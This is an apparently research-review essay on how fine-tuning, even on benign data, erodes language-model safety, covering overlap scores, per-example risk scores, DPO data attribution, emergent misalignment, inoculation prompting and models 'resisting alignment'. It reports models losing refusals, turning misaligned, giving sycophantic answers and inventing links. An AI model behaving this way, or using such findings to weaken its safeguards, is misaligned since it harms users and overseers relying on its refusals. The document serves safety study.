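Training on harmless data often damages safety. This is surprising if safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions, because a random change to 3 billion weights would put only about one part in three million of its squared length into any given set of 1,000 directions. Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to the curved path that training follows. The first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, but the gradient, which determines each step, changes as the weights move and can bend the path toward them. Under their assumptions, the distance travelled in the sensitive directions grows at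 least with the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least with the fourth power of time. At that rate, doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by sixteen.

The argument has three conditions: safety must depend on few directions, training must at first avoid them, and curvature must push the path into them. Springer and colleagues confirmed that the Fisher matrix is dominated by a few directions. They did not measure the curvature, which they consider too expensive to compute, so the fourth-power law is a consequence of assumptions that nobody has checked in a real model. It cannot describe the whole of Cao and colleagues' runs, in which much of the rise in harmful compliance came in the first eighth of training. Fourth-power growth would have produced only about one four-thousandth of the final damage by then. (The law applies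 only to early training and to the probability of good answers, not to compliance rates, so these runs do not refute it.)

The practical tool that comes out of this theory is the Overlap Score:

OS = (P · ΔW)ᵀ F (P · ΔW)

ΔW is fine-tuning's change to a weight matrix, written as one long list of numbers, and P randomly compresses that list to 4,096 numbers to make the calculation feasible. F comes from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A high score means that fine-tuning moved the weights in directions that those safe answers are sensitive to.

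Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Three datasets count as benign: SamSum, a set of chat summaries, and random samples of 100 examples each from Alpaca and GSM8K. "Alpaca top 100" contains Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. "Pure bad" consists of openly harmful requests with harmful answers.

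| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
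| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Pure bad | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the two sets of bad advice and the openly harmful data than for the benign datasets. Its one miss among the seven datasets was Alpaca top 100, which raised Llama's harm rating to 3.70 although its score did not stand out. This miss is serious because Alpaca top 100 is the only dataset of the seven that looks innocent but harms both models badly. A developer could reject the financial and medical advice just by reading it, but would need the forecast to catch Alpaca top 100.

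GSM8K is in the benign group with low scores, but training on it brought Qwen's measured harm to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 from bad financial advice. For Qwen, the score therefore matched the researchers' dataset labels better than it matched the harm.

With LoRA, the method most people use for later fine-tuning, the link between the score and harm was no longer clear. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so a Fisher matrix computed beforehand no longer describes the model well. The LoRA results also count against the claim that the loss of safety is unavoidable, since Llama's rating was 1.10 after fine-tuning on either SamSum or GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before.

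Springer and colleagues' score can't forecast risk before fine-tuning, because its formula contains ΔW, which exists only once someone has fine-tuned the model. Perin and colleagues' weight ratio has the same limitation. Springer and colleagues nevertheless present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, from only the fine-tuning dataset and a Fisher matrix. Estimating ΔW from the first few training steps might not help, since those steps look harmless according to the curvature argument. The score also grows with the square of the size of ΔW, so a run that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction scores four times as high. Some of the difference in scores between datasets may therefore reflect how far the weights moved rather than the direction they moved in.

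### Whether safety has directions of its own

The Overlap Score and Perin and colleagues' safety subspace both assume that certain directions in the weights are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built a safety subspace for each model much as Perin and colleagues did. They then fine-tuned each safe model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay in the supposed safety subspace.

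The subspace captured the same share of the harmful change as of the mathematical one, and no more than a random subspace of equal size did. A subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful change. But the part it captured produced more harmful behaviour after harmful training, and better mathematics after mathematical training, than the parts random subspaces captured. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has large effects in these directions.

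They also ran the experiment in reverse, with a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Deleting the part of the weight change inside the subspace reduced both harm and mathematical skill. A selective effect would have been hard to detect in this test, because the mixture raised the average harm rating of Qwen2.5-7B only from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison of whole weight changes is stronger evidence. The harmful change overlapped most with the mathematical one, even though one would expect harmful training and safety training to act on the same parts of the network, since they pull behaviour in opposite directions.

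A score based only on overlap with these powerful directions would raise false alarms, because it would flag useful and harmful training alike. A dataset that moves the weights a long way in these directions will change the model's behaviour, but the change may be a useful one, such as better arithmetic. This does not rule out the Overlap Score, which instead finds its directions from the model's sensitivity on safe answers. Nor does it account for the success of LoX, in which strengthening the largest components of safety training protected refusals in most tests.

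Ponkshe and colleagues go too far when they extend their conclusion to activations. They found that the main directions in which activations vary overlap heavily between harmful prompts and mathematics prompts, sometimes more than between two sets of harmful prompts. But two groups can vary in the same directions and still be easy to tell apart, like two parallel sheets of paper with a gap between them. Cao and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in models of the same families. The overlap shows that harmful prompts have no region of activation space to themselves, but it doesn't show that a linear probe cannot recognize them.

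### Scoring single examples

One way around the problem of shared directions is to compare two of them. The risk score of Wang and colleagues does this with the directions toward their harmful and their safety-trained version of the model:

risk(z) = Σ [ u(z) · V(danger) − u(z) · V(safety) ]

Here u(z) is the weight change from one step on example z, scaled to length one in each weight matrix, and the sum runs over all the matrices. Anything the two directions share, such as a general tendency to follow instructions, should largely cancel. When Wang and colleagues dropped the safety term, the score still found the worst examples but no longer ordered the rest correctly. The scaling mattered more. Without it, short answers received high scores whether or not they were harmful, and the gap in harmful compliance between the riskiest and safest data shrank from 69 points to 13.

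To test the ranking, they divided the examples in Dolly and in Alpaca into five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. For comparison, they used a reward model, an existing network that rates how safe a text is without using the internal representations of the model to be trained. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each copy answered after training on Dolly. For the danger direction, it shows the better of two versions.

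| Model | Ranking method | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Risk score | 71 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 60 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk score | 80 | 57 | 37 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 68 | 43 | 19 | 38 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | Risk score | 45 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Reward model | 44 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

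The test covered 12 settings, combining three models, two datasets and two danger directions. In 10 of them, compliance fell at every step from the riskiest of five groups to the safest. A random ranking would put five groups in the right order once in 120 attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even though the settings share models and data. This is much stronger statistical evidence than any ranking of whole models has produced.

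The advantage over the reward model is smaller. The average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 49.9 points for the risk score and 43.8 for the reward model. The risk score's gap also varied with the data used to build the danger direction, from 55.3 points with BeaverTails to 44.5 with Aegis, another collection of harmful text. A developer who just wants to discard the worst examples would do nearly as well by scoring them with an off-the-shelf safety model. Some of the risk in "harmless" instruction data must therefore be visible in the text. The internal measurement mainly adds a better ordering of the examples between the two extremes.

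The scores also carry over to other models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B correctly ordered the damage in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Scores from LoRA also correctly ordered the damage from full fine-tuning, whereas the Overlap Score had not matched the results under LoRA. But even when scores from another model order the damage correctly, they can be a poor guide to which data is safe. After training on the examples that were safest by Qwen's scores, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 28% of harmful requests, compared with at most 14% when Llama's own scores were used. The calculation also works best from a checkpoint at which the model's safety is already changing fast, and finding one takes a preliminary fine-tuning run.

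Scoring training examples one at a time misses their combined effect. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from one cluster, which consisted of requests for lists. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56%. Training on 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data raised it only to 41%. For Dolly, the corresponding figures were 69% and 52%. A narrow set of examples can therefore damage safety more than a set whose examples each look more dangerous.

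Hsiung and colleagues propose a different warning sign, the similarity between the later training data and the data used for safety fine-tuning. They built safety training sets from examples that were most similar to Alpaca, least similar, or randomly selected, and then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on Alpaca. With 5,000 safety examples, the rate of harmful answers was 45% for the most similar set and 40% for the least similar, which fits the idea that similarity makes safety fragile. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 48% and 45%, but the random set, which had intermediate similarity, led to more harmful answers than either, so other differences between the sets had at least as much effect as similarity.

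### Tracing and predicting the effects of preference data

Companies use preference data (pairs of preferred and rejected answers) in DPO to make models more helpful, but this data can also weaken refusals. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated a case that arose unintentionally. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. After DPO, it complied when the request included such an instruction but still refused otherwise.

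The method starts from 150 prompts on which the two versions of the model behave differently. For each prompt, it runs both answers through the earlier version and subtracts the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer to get a direction. The probe is the average of these directions. The method also computes a direction for every training pair by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, then ranks the pairs by how close their directions are to the probe. Pairs near the top included requests for a degrading comic text about a real athlete and a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In both, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

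Goodfire then tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating the DPO training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, cut harmful answers by 63% on 120 new prompts. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing everything from the four that the probe implicated most gave the largest reduction, 84%.

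When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, choosing them with the probe reduced harm more than choosing them with a language-model judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers, or with a gradient-based method. Both alternatives did better than the probe when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs. So the judge, which only reads the text, was at least as good as the probe at finding the very worst examples, much as the reward model was in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, not counting the cost of building the probe. To build it, Goodfire sampled several hundred answers to each of 8,000 candidate prompts and had a language model grade them all, which took more grading than the judge needed for the training data.

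The retraining shows that the highest-ranked pairs caused much of the harm. But this method explains the harm only after the fact, because the probe requires a model that has already stopped refusing harmful requests.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, made an actual forecast. Their material was Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 models. Before any DPO, they ran both answers of each pair through a sparse autoencoder, grouped related features, and sorted the pairs by topic. For each topic and group of features, they calculated

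Δ = average(u, inside the topic) − average(u, outside it)

where u is positive if the features occur more in the preferred answer and negative if they occur more in the rejected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that u for features linked to refusing is −0.4 in dangerous requests dressed up as fiction and +0.1 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.5, and the forecast is that training will weaken refusals of such requests. Subtracting the outside average removes differences that run through the whole dataset, for example because preferred answers are longer.

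They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured how the features in its answers had changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation between groups of features (an R² of 0.9). This is impressive, but the figure covers features of all kinds, including formatting and tone, and DPO explicitly trains a model to favour what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. It does not mean that the method can predict a harmful-compliance rate to within 10%. Dolci contains many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, so they forecast that refusals would weaken, but not by how much. Refusals did weaken. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a user asks for details of an illegally modified handgun for a thriller. The model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

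Bhalla and colleagues found the same loss of safety in four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Their most reliable remedy was to change the reward during training:

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a concept instead, and rewarding refusal in this way raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the general improvement from DPO. Removing the suspect pairs could only stop the model from learning to comply. Such comparisons require the exact data, checkpoints and training recipe, and Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, publishes all of them. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results, since it is building these techniques into a product, but the open materials allow other groups to repeat the work.

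Unlike persona vectors, this method does not need a list of traits to look for. It found one cluster of pairs that rewards sycophantic replies to nonsensical physics questions and another that rewards a peculiar genre of fan fiction, neither of which an ordinary safety test would cover. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Many of these clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect is small and hard to detect. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four such behaviours during training, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one of them, inventing web links in answers about sensitive topics.

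## Forecasting on which prompts the harm will appear

Bhalla and colleagues forecast the overall effect of preference data better than its effect on particular kinds of prompt, but a safety tester needs to know which prompts to try. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, a problem that an ordinary safety test would have missed.

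### Distance from the training data

According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, emergent misalignment is strongest on prompts that the model already represented much like the harmful training prompts. To measure this, they take a released chat model before any harmful training, run it on every training prompt, and record the residual stream in a middle layer at the prompt's last token. The average of these activations is the centre of the training set, m. They record the activations for a test prompt, a, in the same way and calculate

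distance = 1 − (a · m) / (‖a‖ ‖m‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between a and m, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way.

Suppose the network computed just two numbers, and the training set had two prompts, at (1, 4) and (5, 4). Their centre is (3, 4). A test prompt at (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, with the centre, and so a distance of 0.04. Another at (5, 0) has a cosine of 15/25, or 0.6, and a distance of 0.4. The first test prompt is closer to the centre, so it is forecast to draw the more harmful answer after training.

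Li and colleagues tested this in twelve settings that combined six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters with four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of real conversations. To filter out prompts that leave no room for a harmful answer, the researchers gave 2,000 prompts to a smaller model instructed to be evil and kept the 822 whose answers scored above 50 on a 0-to-100 scale of evilness. GPT-5.4 assigned these scores and also scored the retrained models' answers in the main experiment.

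They then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and averaged the evil scores in each bin. Bins farther from the training data had lower scores in all twelve settings, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. The average was −0.07 for the same models before the harmful training, so the nearby prompts had not already been producing worse answers.

### From bins to single prompts

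Averaging over bins removes most of the differences between individual prompts, and this makes a correlation look stronger. If the relationship is a straight line and the remaining variation is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of r for single prompts becomes roughly

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

in bins of n prompts. With r = −0.22 and n = 20, the result is −0.71, close to the average of −0.72 that Li and colleagues report for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Distance could therefore account for as little as 5% of the variation between single prompts and still produce their result. They give no correlation for single prompts, so the real figure may be higher or lower. Binning cannot create a trend out of nothing, as the near-zero result before training confirms, but the headline number describes groups of prompts. It could help a tester decide which groups to examine first,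 but not whether one particular prompt is safe.

Part of the variation between prompts comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores correlated 0.60 with GPT-5.4's. Two other language models agreed with GPT-5.4 about equally well on 1,000 answers. Li and colleagues consider this reliable enough, though the correlation is only moderate. Random scoring errors would hide part of a real relationship, so they are no reason to doubt that one exists. A consistent bias would be worse. For example, if GPT-5.4 judged bad advice more harshly than people do, prompts asking for advice, which tend to lie near the three advice datasets, would seem more dangerous than they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off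 scores.

Li and colleagues also reported each correlation for the layer where it was strongest, which they could identify only after the harmful training. The correlation was negative in many layers, so the finding doesn't depend on a single one. But a forecaster who had to choose a layer before that training should expect a weaker correlation.

The forecast also depends on the distance measure. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, straight-line distance reversed the forecast, and prompts farther from the training data drew worse answers. Straight-line distance depends on the size of the activations, but cosine distance does not. In the toy example, doubling the first test prompt to (8, 6) leaves its cosine distance at 0.04 but increases its straight-line distance from 1.4 to 5.4. Gemma's activations differ greatly in size and very little in angle, so straight-line distance mostly measured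 size. Size alone, which makes no use of the training data, had a binned correlation of +0.75 with the evil scores, as strong as the typical result for cosine distance.

### Risky prompts or similar prompts

The Gemma result suggests a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, which is that some prompts may elicit harmful answers whatever the training data. Li and colleagues provide relevant evidence by comparing fine-tuning on insecure code with two other ways of making a model misbehave. One was a system prompt telling the original model to be evil, and the other was eight examples of evil answers placed before the question. They used four models and all 2,000 prompts, without the filter. The table shows the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data.

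| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

In the first column, the result holds without the filter. Li and colleagues conclude from the averages (−0.75, −0.08 and +0.43) that emergent misalignment is different from adopting an evil persona. But the average for the evil system prompt hides large differences between models. In OLMo, the system prompt produced the same correlation as fine-tuning without any training on insecure code, so distance must be a proxy there for some other property of the prompts. In Gemma, the system prompt produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction, so the same explanation cannot account for Gemma's result after fine-tuning.

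One such property may be open-endedness, or how much freedom a prompt leaves in the response. A request for a poem, for example, leaves more than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the open-endedness of each prompt and found that more open-ended prompts lay closer to the three advice datasets. Those datasets account for eight of the twelve settings, so open-endedness could explain some of the correlation in all eight. It was not strongly related to distance from the insecure-code data, so this objection does not apply to the other four settings.

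Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that a rating of this kind is predictive by itself. A language model rated how much room each test prompt left for a coherent but misaligned answer. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts with higher ratings tended to draw more misaligned answers. The rating requires no access to the network's internals, so distance is worth measuring only if it predicts better than the rating. Li and colleagues did not compare distance with such a rating.

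Askin and colleagues also trained models on twelve harmful datasets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for example, is more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarizing a medical text. This pattern cannot be explained only by some prompts being more susceptible than others, because it changed with the training data.

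Li and colleagues provide similar evidence by rewriting their datasets. They turned bad medical advice into code, so that a question about blood donation became a request for a function that decides who may donate, and they turned insecure code into conversational advice. Although the content was the same, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions on the standard test questions. The test questions were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. The result fits the idea that training does more harm when its prompts resemble the test prompts, though a model may simply learn less about giving bad advice from a function than from a conversation.

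### Other forecasts from the untouched model

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted scores for single prompts without putting them into bins. They tested two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 320 harmful requests or 1,414 everyday questions, and averaged the scores of at least 50 answers to each prompt. A statistical model then predicted these averages from the activations each prompt produced before the harmful training. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation on prompts it had not seen. This is more than the 5% in the calculation above, but the method had two advantages. Averaging 50 answers removes much of the randomness, and the statistical model learned from the fine-tuned model's scores, which do not exist until the training is over. Li and colleagues' distance does not require these scores.

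A third method takes a single training step into account. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how strongly a model prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one, by subtracting the logarithms of their probabilities. This margin, M, can be calculated for each test prompt. The forecast is

R = ∇M · u

where ∇M is the weight change that would raise the margin fastest and u is the first step of fine-tuning on the harmful data. A positive R means that the first step already pushes the model toward the misaligned answer. Over 75 prompts, R correlated between 0.77 and 0.80 with how far the margin had moved during up to 375 steps of training on Qwen2.5-14B.

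Those are high figures for unbinned prompts. Yet Nadaf found that R mostly predicts how easily a prompt's margin moves under any training. The correlation was similar when the same insecure code came with the explanation that it was for teaching, a change that normally prevents most emergent misalignment. The models' actual answers also fitted the theory poorly. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

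*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) used harmless training data to test whether similarity between training and test questions causes the harm. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as breeding farm animals. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, while broad safety tests showed almost no change. Before this training, the models represented the two sets of questions very similarly. When the researchers made these representations less similar, by subtracting the test questions' average activations during training, misalignment fell substantially in most settings.

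This supports the mechanism behind Li and colleagues' distance more directly than any correlation. However, the models learned the training data less well under the intervention, which could explain some of the improvement. Bakman and colleagues also wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the experiment shows that similarity can have an effect, but not how well it would identify dangerous prompts in a large and varied collection.

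### Small changes of wording

Distance is almost useless for predicting which prompts will produce worse answers when the prompts differ only in wording. Li and colleagues took eight standard test questions and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each, in 200 different ways. The average evilness of the answers varied between versions of the same question, with a spread of 51 to 74 points depending on the model. In three models, the correlation between distance and evilness was between −0.06 and −0.12, and for paraphrases of the questions it ranged from −0.23 to +0.07.

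They had more success with the direction in the original model's activations that best predicted the fine-tuned model's evil scores on the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts. Positions along this direction correlated with evilness at 0.53 to 0.75 for the random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for the paraphrases, again in binned data. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, this one requires scores from a model that has already had the harmful training. It can help to search for further dangerous wordings in that model but cannot predict them before training.

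### Is there one direction for misalignment?

A tester would not need to know the training data if all misaligned models changed in the same way. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues argued that they roughly do. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a direction as the difference between its average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. A persona vector is similar but comes from contrasting prompts. The directions from models trained on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Syed (2026) recounts in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* that a direction extracted from one fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model could also remove misaligned behaviour from others.

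Li and colleagues found the same agreement between conversational datasets, but not between those datasets and code. The table gives the cosines between directions, averaged over layers.

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
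| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

("Unpopular tastes" is a set of odd aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for recorders played out of tune, which also causes emergent misalignment.)

Li and colleagues then tried to repair the OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction from its activations reduced this rate to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead more than tripled the original rate, to 15.28%, so a developer who assumed that direction was universal would have made the model worse. This result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with removing a random direction,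 so other disturbances might also have made the model worse.

The direction from the code model may also represent something besides misalignment. Syed trained four small models on insecure code and found that 37% to 66% of their answers to questions unrelated to programming contained code or code-like text, up from 3%. If the misaligned answers of such a model contain more code than its aligned ones, the difference between the averages will partly reflect the presence of code. A low cosine with the medical direction would then be weak evidence about whether the two models share a tendency to cause harm.

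Later studies support Soligo and colleagues on advice data. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads, the units within each attention layer, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Restoring the outputs that each copy's top five heads had before the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy, with a smaller drop in the medical copy, from 38.9% to 22.9%. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had much less effect in all three copies.

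Nadaf found a shared structure that includes code, but in a model that had received no harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, attributing them first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. The differences in activations defined a small subspace for each of four domains, code and three kinds of advice. The code and advice subspaces overlapped by about half, compared with less than a thousandth for random subspaces. Keeping the activations out of the shared subspace during harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf also tested whether finished models had moved in the same direction, but only for advice data, where the similarity was 0.90.

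These results are compatible. A chat model may have a general representation of a reckless speaker, which training on bad advice uses in much the same way each time, while training on code changes other things as well. A direction from one harmful dataset can therefore be useful to testers for similar datasets in the same model, but they need to check it everywhere else. Directions that Syed transferred from one model family to another reduced unwanted code, but random directions often did so just as well.

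### When a suppressed behaviour returns

When a developer has already suppressed a model's harmful behaviour, the task is to predict which prompts will bring it back without further training. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on harmful data and add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to every example. They leave the instruction out when people use the model, hoping that the model will misbehave only when it receives that instruction.

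The hope is only partly justified. *Inoculation Prompting (2025)* reported that models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well by default, but became misaligned under the system prompt "You write insecure code" and even under "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the original instruction, including some with the opposite meaning, could also trigger misalignment.

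In a workshop study, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would bring back the harmful behaviour. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, using the same inoculation instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction. The researchers tested 18 system prompts, ranging from "You give bad advice" to "Answer as yourself". For each, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations just before it answered and its average activations on the training examples. They took these measurements on different questions from those in the behavioural test.

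This similarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. A standard measure of how close two prompts are in meaning, calculated from their text alone, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, in which inoculation suppressed a habit of answering in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activation similarity and −0.24 and −0.19 for the text measure. A request to write like a town crier has little in common with "You always capitalize your responses", so it makes sense that comparing the texts would miss the connection.

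These numbers probably overstate the advantage over text somewhat, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation in each case, while the text measure had no comparable setting to adjust. The test also used only eighteen hand-picked prompts, several of which are open requests for bad behaviour. The activations come from the model after its harmful training, so unlike Li and colleagues' distance, they cannot help a developer decide whether to train on the data. After training, though, a developer could use them to rank thousands of possible system prompts and test only those closest to the training examples. This would save work, because measuring a prompt's activations takes much less computation than generating and grading hundreds of answers to it.

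## Measuring the drift back toward the earlier model

A system prompt brings back a suppressed behaviour only while the prompt is present. Later fine-tuning may have a more lasting effect, moving the whole model back toward its state before safety training. If so, anyone who has the earlier version knows the direction of that movement in advance, and the first few training steps might show how strongly a model is moving in that direction.

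Measuring the drift can help forecast reversion only if the drift exists, causes at least part of the reversion, and differs in early size between models that will revert and models that won't. Researchers have fairly good evidence that the drift exists, some evidence that it contributes to reversion, and hardly any that its early size differs between the two groups.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of elasticity. They claim that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and that a little further training is enough to start the return. They treat a model as a text compressor. A text to which the model assigns a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to store, and a less likely one takes more, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. They argue that a model with limited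 capacity saves the most bits by fitting its largest dataset, the pretraining data, so it retains what it learned from the much smaller safety dataset less strongly.

When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, the fit to each dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

(loss of fit to safety data) / (loss of fit to pretraining data) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of safety data)

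Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches further. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen by about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data changed.

In the theorem, the model's fit to both datasets worsens, but it loses its safety training much faster than the rest of its training, so it doesn't strictly return to its pretrained state, despite what the name suggests. The theorem also treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, so the order of training has no effect, and the only thing that matters about the new data is their amount. That is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' runs, in which equally long training on Alpaca and on GSM8K had very different effects on refusals.

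In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on the earlier ones' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the losses may have been lower simply because the earlier checkpoints wrote more uniform text.

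Another experiment trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper as Qwen models increased in size from 0.5 to 4 to 7 billion parameters, and as TinyLlama's pretraining increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. These results are the basis for the claim that elasticity grows with model size and pretraining data. But unsafe examples directly train a model to be harmful, and larger models may just learn faster from them. Size also doesn't reliably predict the loss of safety across model families, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in Cao and colleagues' study lost fewer refusals than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

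The result on safe examples is hard to reconcile with the spring law, under which behavior learned from a larger safety dataset should change less, as a stiffer spring does. Perin and colleagues' results fit the law, since Llama-2 copies trained on more safety data kept more of their refusals after mathematics training. One difference is that Perin and colleagues used harmless data in the later training, while Ji and colleagues used harmful data.

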